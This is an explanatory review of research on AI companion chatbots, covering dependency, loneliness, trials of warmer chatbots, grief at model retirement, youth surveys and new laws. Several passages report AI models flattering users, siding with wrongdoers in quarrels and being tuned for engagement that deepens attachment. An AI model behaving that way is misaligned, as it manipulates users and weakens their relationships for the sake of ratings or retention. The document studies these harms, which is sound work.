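Most of the 63.2% reflects ordinary use of companion apps, since people who open one can be expected to treat the character as a companion. One user, for example, was counted in the first row for asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Compulsion, exclusivity and loss of autonomy, the behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance, appeared in far fewer conversations.

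For the 10.5% figure, the coders counted a harm only if it was linked to the AI, so a user who merely described a miserable marriage did not qualify. But they counted even minor harms. One of the 12 cases is a short chat in which a user and a newly met character fell out over a joke. Dependency is also on the list of harms, so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm is true by definition.

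However, a transcript shows lost sleep or a neglected friend only if the user mentions it. The donors were also volunteers, and even in a random sample of this size, 12 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 18%.

The most serious cases mix benefit and distress. One user treated a companion called Alaric as a romantic partner and credited him with saving their life. The user also felt guilty about not making enough time for him and worried that he no longer cared whether they came back.

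### Detecting the behaviours automatically

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could find the 14 behaviours. They ran the models on their own computers, so a companion company could run a similar check without sending private chats to another firm.

The study scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. To pass, a detector needed at least 0.70 and good performance on messages that did not show the behaviour. At least one detector passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours. Claims of exclusivity were among the easiest to detect, at 0.96, while treating the AI as a genuine companion only just reached 0.70. No detector found the single case of compulsive return or any of the five cases in which users saw no need to talk to others. These two behaviours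 are among the most worrying on the list, but six examples are too few for a fair test.

The scores would be lower in a live app. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour, but only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection claimed exclusivity. A detector that found 95% of real cases in the tests, with 95% of its alarms correct, would wrongly flag 1.25% of other messages. At those rates, it would find about 15 of the 16 real cases in the full collection and raise about 159 false alarms.

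Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than single messages. This would also reduce false alarms, because random errors are scattered across many users, while real cases tend to cluster in a few conversations.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Donated chats can't show whether a chatbot's design causes attachment, because users choose their own companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned chatbots at random to avoid this problem. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

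The researchers made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to push its replies toward relationship-seeking. This trait included humour, claims of feelings and experiences, and signs of interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier sessions.

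The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Unless marked SD (standard deviations), the differences are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
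| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship later | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Mood just after talking | +2.5 | Declined with warm versions |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) | |

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addictions people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern in people who used the warm chatbots, who enjoyed them less as the weeks passed but became sadder about losing them.

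This matters for companies that sell subscriptions, because someone who enjoys a companion less than they did but would hate to lose it may still renew. It also matters for training chatbots, because a preference test based on one conversation measures a warm chatbot's appeal when it is greatest. The trial suggests that such tests overstate how much people will like the chatbot a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked with a moderately warm version and were lower with the warmest. On the same warmth scale, where 0 is Llama's normal manner and 0.5 is the moderately warm version, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so general assistants have been moving toward the level at which people become most attached.

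Memory made little difference, even though people clearly noticed it and companies sell it as a way to deepen a relationship. One possible reason is that 20 short chats give a chatbot little worth remembering.

### One more case of dependency for every 23 people

Averages can hide problems in a minority of people, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers called a signal of dependency formation.

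They calculated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, a rise from about 21% of people to about 25%. For people who both had a warm chatbot and discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11, a rise from about 18% to 27%. Most people who showed the pattern would thus have done so with a cold chatbot too.

The label also sounds more serious than the measure, which is based on the direction of the two trends and not on whether anyone lost sleep, money or friends. Sadness about ending rose mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, and many people would be a little sad at the end of any pleasant routine.

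A month of discussing personal matters with a chatbot led people to report slightly worse emotional health than a month of discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the personal group had got worse or just not improved, the researchers compared them with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The personal group had about the same emotional health as these people, while the politics group had better emotional health. So the personal conversations probably did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

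### Two more trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT in text, neutral-voice or engaging-voice mode, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

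None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever version they had. This second finding has attracted attention as evidence of harm, but it is a correlation, because the trial randomised which version people got and not how long they used it. People who were already doing worse may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

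People who had used companion apps before the trial were more emotionally dependent at the end of it, which may be because those apps had created a habit or because of the kind of person who uses them. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they could not separate the chatbot's effects from changes that might have happened over the four weeks anyway.

In the transcripts, people disclosed more about themselves by text than by voice, and text conversations were more emotional, possibly because people can type in private while others are in the room. A company therefore doesn't need a lifelike voice to get people to confide in its product, and safeguards that focus on voices and avatars could miss much of the emotional use.

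Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

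Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their interactions with family and friends. This suggests which people a companion may influence most, but not whether the influence is good, because the measure recorded only the size of the impact. Someone who felt greatly helped got the same score as someone who felt greatly harmed.

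All three trials assigned modest daily use to people, most of whom had not sought out a companion. Character.AI users average two hours a day, at least 12 times the ten minutes that Replika users were asked to spend. The trials make it unlikely that a few minutes a day changes the average adult much in a month, but they provide little evidence about someone who has spent every evening with a companion for two years.

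### Relief tonight and loneliness next year

Julian De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, has also tested whether AI companions relieve loneliness. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he found that they reduced it about as much as interacting with another person did. In one experiment, which lasted a week, the relief recurred from day to day.

That result can be true even if companions make some people lonelier in the long run. Suppose a man's loneliness is 6 out of 10 before his evening chat, and the chat lowers it to 4 for the night. Because he feels better, he goes out less, and his usual level rises by 0.05 points a week. After 40 weeks it has reached 8, and a chat only brings it back to 6, where he started. A study that measures him before and after each chat will find a two-point benefit every time, even though one that compares January with October will find that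 he has become two points lonelier.

The figures are invented, and the example assumes that he goes out less. Comfort from a companion could also give him the confidence to ring a friend, and then his usual level would fall. There is little evidence for displacement. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used the chatbot more spent less time with others, but that is the same correlation as before. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of social health after people used warm chatbots for four weeks. However, the lift in mood after each conversation shrank over the month, so relief may fade even for people who don't withdraw from anyone.

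Studies of real users over longer periods offer some support for the worry. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined users' own accounts with quasi-experiments, which looked for changes in social media posts after people started using a companion on their own rather than being assigned one. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, researcher Talayeh Aledavood warns users not to assume that what feels good now will be good for them later, and says the effects depend heavily on context.

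### Do companions make people unhappy, or do unhappy people seek companions?

The best-known evidence linking AI companions to low wellbeing is *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats.

Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used the app equally intensively (coefficient −0.48). The association was also negative, but weaker, when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions (−0.32) or from their chats (−0.27).

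Zhang and colleagues reported that this gap was wider among people who used the app more intensively and among those who confided more. Adding up the coefficients shows an important difference between the two patterns.

| | Users with other main purposes | Users who came for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wellbeing with more intense use | +0.30 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |
| Change in wellbeing with more self-disclosure | +0.08 | 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 |

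Among people seeking companionship, heavy users had no lower wellbeing than light users. The wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users widened with heavier use only because wellbeing was higher among heavy users who weren't seeking companionship. But the companionship users who were readiest to confide did have lower wellbeing. Both patterns come from the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship in other ways.

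Self-disclosure normally brings people closer and goes with better wellbeing, so the negative result is surprising. A chatbot may offer less than a friend would, since it can't confide anything real in return, visit, or notice that the user looks ill. But what people disclosed suggests a simpler explanation, that those whose wellbeing was already low confided more. The most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress (60.8%), and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide and perhaps fewer people to tell.

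Other details of the study fit this reverse explanation. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship. The wellbeing score included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, on which isolated people would score badly whether or not they used a chatbot. The coefficient for companionship was only −0.22 in a model that controlled for the size of people's offline networks but not for how intensively they used the app. Zhang and colleagues say that a survey at one point in time can't rule out reverse causation.

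Stanford (2026) was less careful in its publicity, announcing that users with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey found that companions did not appear to make up for a lack of friends. It did not measure anyone before and after they sought support, and it did not find that companionship use was more strongly associated with lower wellbeing among people with small networks than among people with large ones.

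A study that follows the same people over time can test whether loneliness or social use of chatbots comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 completed all four surveys. At any given time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

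| Question | One question on emotional isolation | Broader scale of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier or less connected people use chatbots more four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people who used chatbots more become lonelier or less connected four months later? | Yes | No clear effect |

Both measures therefore support the idea that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, while only the less reliable one supports the idea that chatbots cause loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their survey also covers any social use of a chatbot, most of which is probably much lighter than a relationship with a companion.

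The evidence is therefore stronger that unhappy people seek out companions than that companions make people unhappy. This self-selection could account for much of the gap in the Stanford study. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, which then deepen it. Randomised trials avoid self-selection and have found no average loss of wellbeing so far, but none has lasted long enough to test for this feedback loop.

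The average may also combine opposite effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. Thirty interviews can't establish that, but a trial could if it recruited lonely and contented people separately, assigned half of each group to a companion for a year, and compared the effects between the two groups.

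### Is it an addiction?

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of relationships with AI companions and concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. This conclusion is about the limits of the evidence, so users may still be harmed and their feelings may still be real.

Clinicians diagnose an addiction when a person has lost control over a behaviour, it has crowded out the rest of their life, and they continue despite the damage. Many questionnaires instead ask whether people often think about the activity or use it to feel better. A new lover or a keen marathon runner might answer yes to both. The study of companion roles on Reddit, for example, counted what looks like an ordinary crush as two signs of addiction.

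Some of the reported behavior resembles addiction. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that documented withdrawal, tolerance, conflict and relapse among chatbot users, along with disrupted sleep and schoolwork. But most of this evidence comes from online forums and users' own reports, which over-represent people who already believe they have a problem. In the 114 donated conversations, coders found one instance of compulsive return.

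The experimental evidence is also mixed on whether this dependence resembles addiction. Kirk and colleagues found wanting without liking, which is typical of addiction. But the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, whereas a stronger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence. People in the trial also suffered no measurable harm, so they could not show the persistence despite harm that is characteristic of addiction. The researchers therefore thought the risk was more accurately described as displacement of better activities.

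"Attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. A child attached to a parent seeks the parent out when frightened, explores more confidently when the parent is near, and protests when they are separated. A user of an AI companion may well seek comfort from a character and be upset by its absence, but fondness for something familiar could explain much of that behavior. It is harder to show that the character makes the user more confident in the rest of life.

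The label affects what people do about the problem. Calling heavy use an addiction implies that the user has a disorder and suggests treatment. It can also stigmatise an isolated person for whom two hours with a companion is the best part of the day. But it would be a mistake to wait for a recognised diagnosis before acting. When a company discourages people from leaving, many of them can lose an hour of sleep without becoming addicted, and that loss is worth preventing.

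### When a companion changes or disappears

In surveys and forum posts, users say how much a companion means to them. When a company alters or closes the companion, users' behaviour can confirm or contradict what they said. The company also picks the date, so the timing of the loss doesn't depend on what is happening in each user's life.

In February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, blocked erotic role-play. Users kept their companion's name, face and saved history, but many found that it rebuffed them or seemed like someone else. The company restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change. Soulmate's users lost both the character and the service when it closed, and they grieved.

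The third case involved a general assistant. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users mourned even though they kept their accounts and past conversations, because a newer model given the same history did not sound like the companion they knew.

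These cases suggest that people can become attached to a way of speaking as well as to a character or a shared past. That complicates promises to let users take a companion with them when they leave a service. A file of memories and instructions would preserve the history, but not necessarily the part of the companion's personality that came from a particular model.

The grief is good evidence that users had formed a bond, but it is poor evidence of addiction, since people also grieve for friends, pets and cancelled television series. It also doesn't show that the relationship was bad for them. A user who had slept well and seen friends throughout a two-year relationship with a companion could still be devastated when it ended. For some users, the main harm may have been the loss itself, which resulted from the company's decision.

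It is also unclear how many people grieve, because the users who post about a lost companion are those who miss it most, and those who move on leave little trace. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured a milder reaction among a known number of people. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about the ending (66 points out of 100, compared with 36 for those who didn't). But people also say goodbye out of politeness, so spending a few minutes on it doesn't show that they grieved.

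Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s made a much better study possible. Users who were 17 and a half lost their companions, while otherwise very similar users who were 18 and a half kept theirs. Surveying both groups a week after the change and again six months later could have separated the pain of losing a companion from the effect of living without one. If the younger group was sadder at first but by the following spring slept better and saw more of their friends than the older group did, the companions had probably been holding them back, whereas if they were still lonelier, the companions had probably been helping. Some teenagers would have got round the ban with a false birth date, making the comparison less clear, but researchers could have used the company's records to find out how many had stopped.

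## Distorted expectations of other people

Someone can use an AI companion for years without losing sleep or missing work and still come to find people disappointing. A companion replies at any hour and rarely disagrees, and the user owes it nothing in return. Critics worry that users will start to expect the same of people, or will get so little practice at disagreement that they handle it badly.

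The worry that AI companions distort expectations of other people involves three steps, which researchers can test separately. For example, a man's AI companion may reply within seconds, while his girlfriend often takes four hours.

| Step | In his case | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| He learns a standard from the AI | He starts to think that anyone who cared would reply at once | Randomly assign people to a companion and ask what they expect of a partner before and after |
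| He applies it to people | A delay he used to ignore now annoys him | Compare how users and non-users rate the same behaviour by a partner |
| The relationship suffers | They quarrel more, or he stops confiding in her | Follow the couple for a year and question her as well as him |

The process could stop at any step. A user may have different standards for chatbots and people, just as dog owners don't usually expect their friends to greet them at the door the way the dog does.

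### Advice after a quarrel

The best-known experiments test whether a chatbot can cause the same harm more directly, by convincing users that they were right in a quarrel rather than by changing what they expect of other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models side with the user, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

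The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. They then used seven-point scales to rate how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

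| Experiment | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person after disapproving replies (75%) than after approving ones (50%). The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

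Neither a warm style nor the label "AI" changed these effects. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from a machine, but the advice influenced them just as much. For this harm, a companion's affectionate manner may therefore matter less than whether it agrees with the user.

Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions after receiving them. A company that trains its model on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the kind of advice that made people less willing to apologise.

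The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may be because disapproval made people more contrite. An additional experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives some support to that reading. It compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After a single conversation, flattery had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologise, so the two results don't contradict each other.

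In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Someone who always apologises first might benefit from being a little less willing to do so. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the chat, and people who feel defiant then may still apologise the next morning. The Reddit verdicts came from strangers, whereas a loyal friend hears only one side of a quarrel and often agrees with it. The experiments therefore show that an agreeable chatbot gives worse advice than a frank one, but they don't show whether its advice is worse than that of the friends people would otherwise ask.

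### Judging friends by a chatbot

The other experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* come closer to testing expectations. In one, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

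A three-week trial examined the social lives of 1,364 US adults. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas.

| Outcome | Flattering chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions (out of 7) | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| How much more people felt understood by others than by the chatbot | 0.13 points | 0.56 points |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | |
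| Time spent with others | No clear difference | |

People who used the flattering chatbot saw others just as much and felt about as well understood by them, but enjoyed their company slightly less, which is roughly what the expectations argument predicts. The researchers linked about 41% of the drop in satisfaction to the narrower gap between the chatbot and people.

The difference in satisfaction could also have come from the flattering chatbot's advice, which was more self-centred and which participants were more inclined to follow. Someone who refused a friend's request on its advice might have a less pleasant week without having raised their standards. The researchers had also chosen topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The difference was only a fifth of a point, on a measure they had labelled exploratory in advance. A follow-up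 could distinguish between the explanations by having participants rate the same recorded conversation between two friends before and after the three weeks.

People in romantic relationships with AI describe more directly how their standards changed. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, one participant contrasted her AI companion with a former boyfriend who "would not listen at all". Another, whose companion had the persona of a multimillionaire chief executive, felt that he had distorted her idea of what a partner might be like. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, calls this the "ideal partner effect". Some of the women made dating a lower priority, and some worried about the long-term consequences.

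Higher standards can be realistic. A woman who used to put up with being ignored and now expects a partner to listen has learned something useful. Researchers could distinguish realistic expectations from distorted ones by asking about specific examples. "A partner should listen when I'm upset" is reasonable, while "a partner should never be tired or busy when I need to talk" is a standard no one can meet. If companions make users agree more with the first statement but not the second, they may improve users' choice of partner.

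Companions can also disappoint users. Soul's AI boyfriend sometimes forgot who a user was, and some of the women who used it came to expect less of it or treat it as a tool. A companion's poor memory might even remind people what a human partner does better. If so, improving the technology would remove that protection.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people whose AI companions supplemented a human partnership. It also compares companions to email, which changed how quickly people expect colleagues to answer. Norms like that can affect people who never use the technology. For example, a girlfriend might have to explain why she took four hours to reply.

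In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, participants compared their partners with an AI they saw as perfect, but some thought AI could replace friends more easily than partners. That fits the experiment in which flattery affected expectations of friends and relatives more. Concern about AI romance may therefore be drawing attention away from friendships, which people can more easily let lapse without a break-up. The interviews can't establish how common any of this is, because they covered people who had already formed a bond with an AI. They also didn't include those people's partners and friends.

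### Displacement and stimulation

A companion could also affect relationships by changing how much time people spend together. The displacement hypothesis is that time with AI replaces time with people, while the stimulation hypothesis is that practice and confidence gained with AI lead to more contact with people. Displacement depends on which activity the AI replaces. Two hours of role-play a day don't reduce a user's human contact if they replace television, but ten minutes can if they replace a nightly call to a sister.

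The strongest evidence that AI use displaces human contact comes from people who mostly used AI for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 web addresses with a browser extension. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported more in-person interaction (by 0.18), with no clear change in working time. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended.

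Some participants had asked family members for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. This suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact even when people don't use it as a friend. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned seeking help or interaction from people instead of AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

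The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and reported on their own social lives, and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Giving up any absorbing screen habit might have had a similar effect, but the trial had no third group that gave up a different app to test this. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not benefit more, although they should have if participants simply spent the freed hours socializing. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

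Evidence on companion apps is weaker. The Stanford-led team that surveyed Character.AI users also followed them for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), questioning 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at the end. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with others in person (by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use). Those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

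The team interprets this as displacement, but it asked about time with people only in the second survey. The same result would appear if people lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot. How people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, once the analysis accounted for their earlier wellbeing and current use. Almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return.

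There is also some evidence for stimulation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a chatbot made people more connected to their university and less lonely than a group without one. The Noora trial found that practice with a chatbot improved how autistic people responded to another person, but did not measure whether they saw more people afterwards. The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no clear effect in either direction.

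Research on the early internet is a reason not to draw conclusions too soon. Robert Kraut, a co-author of both the ChatGPT trial and the Character.AI study, reported with colleagues in 1998 that new internet users became less involved with other people. When his team studied the same people again a few years later, most of the ill effects had faded. In a newer sample, internet use was associated with better outcomes for people who already had support and worse outcomes for those who had little.

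That recovery may not happen with companions. The internet became more sociable as friends and relatives came online, but a companion app doesn't connect users with more people as it grows. Social media is a closer comparison in method because, as Zhao and colleagues note, experiments have found that giving it up can increase offline social activity and improve wellbeing. Television and pornography raised similar fears about unrealistic expectations, but neither answers viewers or remembers what they said, so findings about them would be of little use for understanding a companion that does both.

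Better data could separate the hypotheses, because they predict different things.

| Measurement | Displacement | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with people after starting to use a companion | Falls | Rises |
| Contact after giving it up | Recovers | Stays above its original level if the confidence lasts |
| Who suggests meeting | Friends, more often than before | The user, more often than before |
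| Friends' ratings of how the user handles disagreement | Worse, if the user gets less practice | Better |

A year-long randomised trial could collect these data. Participants would record in a daily diary what each conversation replaced, and two friends of each participant would answer the questions about disagreements.

### What young people report

Surveys of teenagers offer some support for both hypotheses, but the wording of the questions makes them weak tests. Robb and Mann's 2025 survey included several questions comparing AI companions with people. The 758 teenagers who had used a companion answered most of these questions.

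| Subject | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Skills practised with AI and used in real life | 39% named at least one | Users |
| Conversations compared with those with real friends | 67% less satisfying, 21% about the same, 10% more satisfying | All teenagers |
| Time with companions compared with friends | 80% more with friends, 13% equal, 6% more with AI | Users |
| Choosing AI over a person for something important | 33% had done so, 4% frequently | Users |

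The 39% figure is the most favourable to stimulation, but it can't show how often practice succeeds. Teenagers could either pick skills from a list or answer that they didn't use companions for practice, and 60% chose the latter. Neither answer fit someone who had practised a skill but never used it with people. In another question, only 18% of all teenagers, or about a quarter of users, said they used companions for conversation or social practice, so some of the 39% may have been crediting the AI with skills they already had. The most common skill was starting conversations (18%), while 11% picked apologising or resolving conflicts, the skill most relevant to the worry about agreeable partners.

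The satisfaction figures include the 28% of respondents who had never used a companion and could only guess. Most users spent more time with friends than with AI, which counts against the idea that companions have already taken over most users' social lives, but the survey did not measure whether they saw their friends less than before. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which announced the results, Common Sense Media's chief executive nevertheless described a generation replacing human relationships.

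The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. The news site Huanqiu adds that the survey covered seven provinces and that just over 30% of families had rules for using AI.

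Xinhua does not specify whether the 20% refers to all the minors or only to those who had used AI. If it refers only to users, the share of all the minors could be as low as about 12%. The answer also describes a wish but doesn't show how long or how often the child had felt it. A child might agree after a bad day at school and spend the next afternoon with friends. Data on how many people each child had talked to that week would have made the survey far more informative.

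In a US survey from March 2026, Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Of these, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. The gap between 5% and 20% could reflect differences between the countries, but it may not, because the questions were so different.

### Children, older adults and socially anxious people

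**Children.** A nine-year-old is still learning what a friend is like and doesn't have an adult's decades of human relationships to compare a companion with. In the 2026 US survey, 11% of young AI users agreed that "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do". The share was 22% among those who found it hard to make friends and 8% among those who did not. Children who agreed may be starting to expect different things of people, or they may be accurately reporting that few people try to understand them.

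Younger children who talk to AI may also get less practice in reading posture and tone of voice, as Ni Zijun of Tsinghua University told Huanqiu. According to the psychologist Anne Maheux in Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, 41% of the top social AI products that children use are marketed for companionship. School gives children some protection, because they have to share, argue and make up with classmates whether they feel like it or not. The risk is probably greater for children who are taught at home or avoid their classmates. The experiments on flattery and expectations recruited adults, so they don't show how strongly children would react.

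**Older adults.** Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that older adults, like children, are especially prone to becoming attached to AI because it is patient and compliant. He may be right about attachment, but an 80-year-old has had a lifetime to form an idea of friendship, which seems less likely to change than a child's. Someone who has outlived most of their friends may also have little human contact left for an AI to displace. A more plausible risk is that a companion changes how relatives behave. A son who knows that his mother has an AI to talk to may feel less guilty about skipping a visit, and a study that asked only the mother about her expectations would miss this.

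The argument that chatbots encourage human contact is strongest for socially anxious people. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) points out that people with social anxiety or past trauma may have few close relationships to lose, and could use a chatbot to practise safely before approaching others. But a companion that is always available could also make avoiding people more comfortable. Avoiding a conversation brings relief, which makes the next one easier to avoid.

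A woman who rehearses a phone call with a chatbot every evening for a month but never makes the call is avoiding it rather than practising for it. An app could ask whether she made the call and, if she hadn't, suggest an easier one. Researchers could test whether asking this leads people to make more calls.

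## Laws and safeguards, and which of them change the incentive

Some laws and safeguards reduce what a company earns from prolonged use, but most inform users, protect children or deal with emergencies without changing those earnings. A company that earns less from prolonged use will more readily accept features that may shorten it, such as having the app ask a user whether she has made the phone call she practised.

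| What the measure acts on | Example | Does it make prolonged use less profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A notice that the character is AI | Only if users leave when they read it |
| The session | A break reminder or a daily time limit | A reminder hardly does. A limit does where advertising pays, but it can save a subscription company money |
| The user | No romantic characters for under-18s | Yes for the excluded users, no for everyone else |
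| The design goal | A ban on fostering dependence | Yes, if regulators can detect it and the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Liability | Damages for a child who comes to harm | Yes, for harm serious enough to bring to court |

### The main laws

| Law | In force from | Whom it mainly protects | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | All users | Disclosure every three hours, crisis protocol |
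| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Crisis protocol, three-hour break reminders for minors |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Two-hour reminders, no fostering of dependence, no virtual partners for minors |
| New York's second law | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features |
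| California's SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for its main duties | Under-18s | Time limits, audits, limits on flattery and romance |

China's rules are the broadest. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026. The rules, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction.

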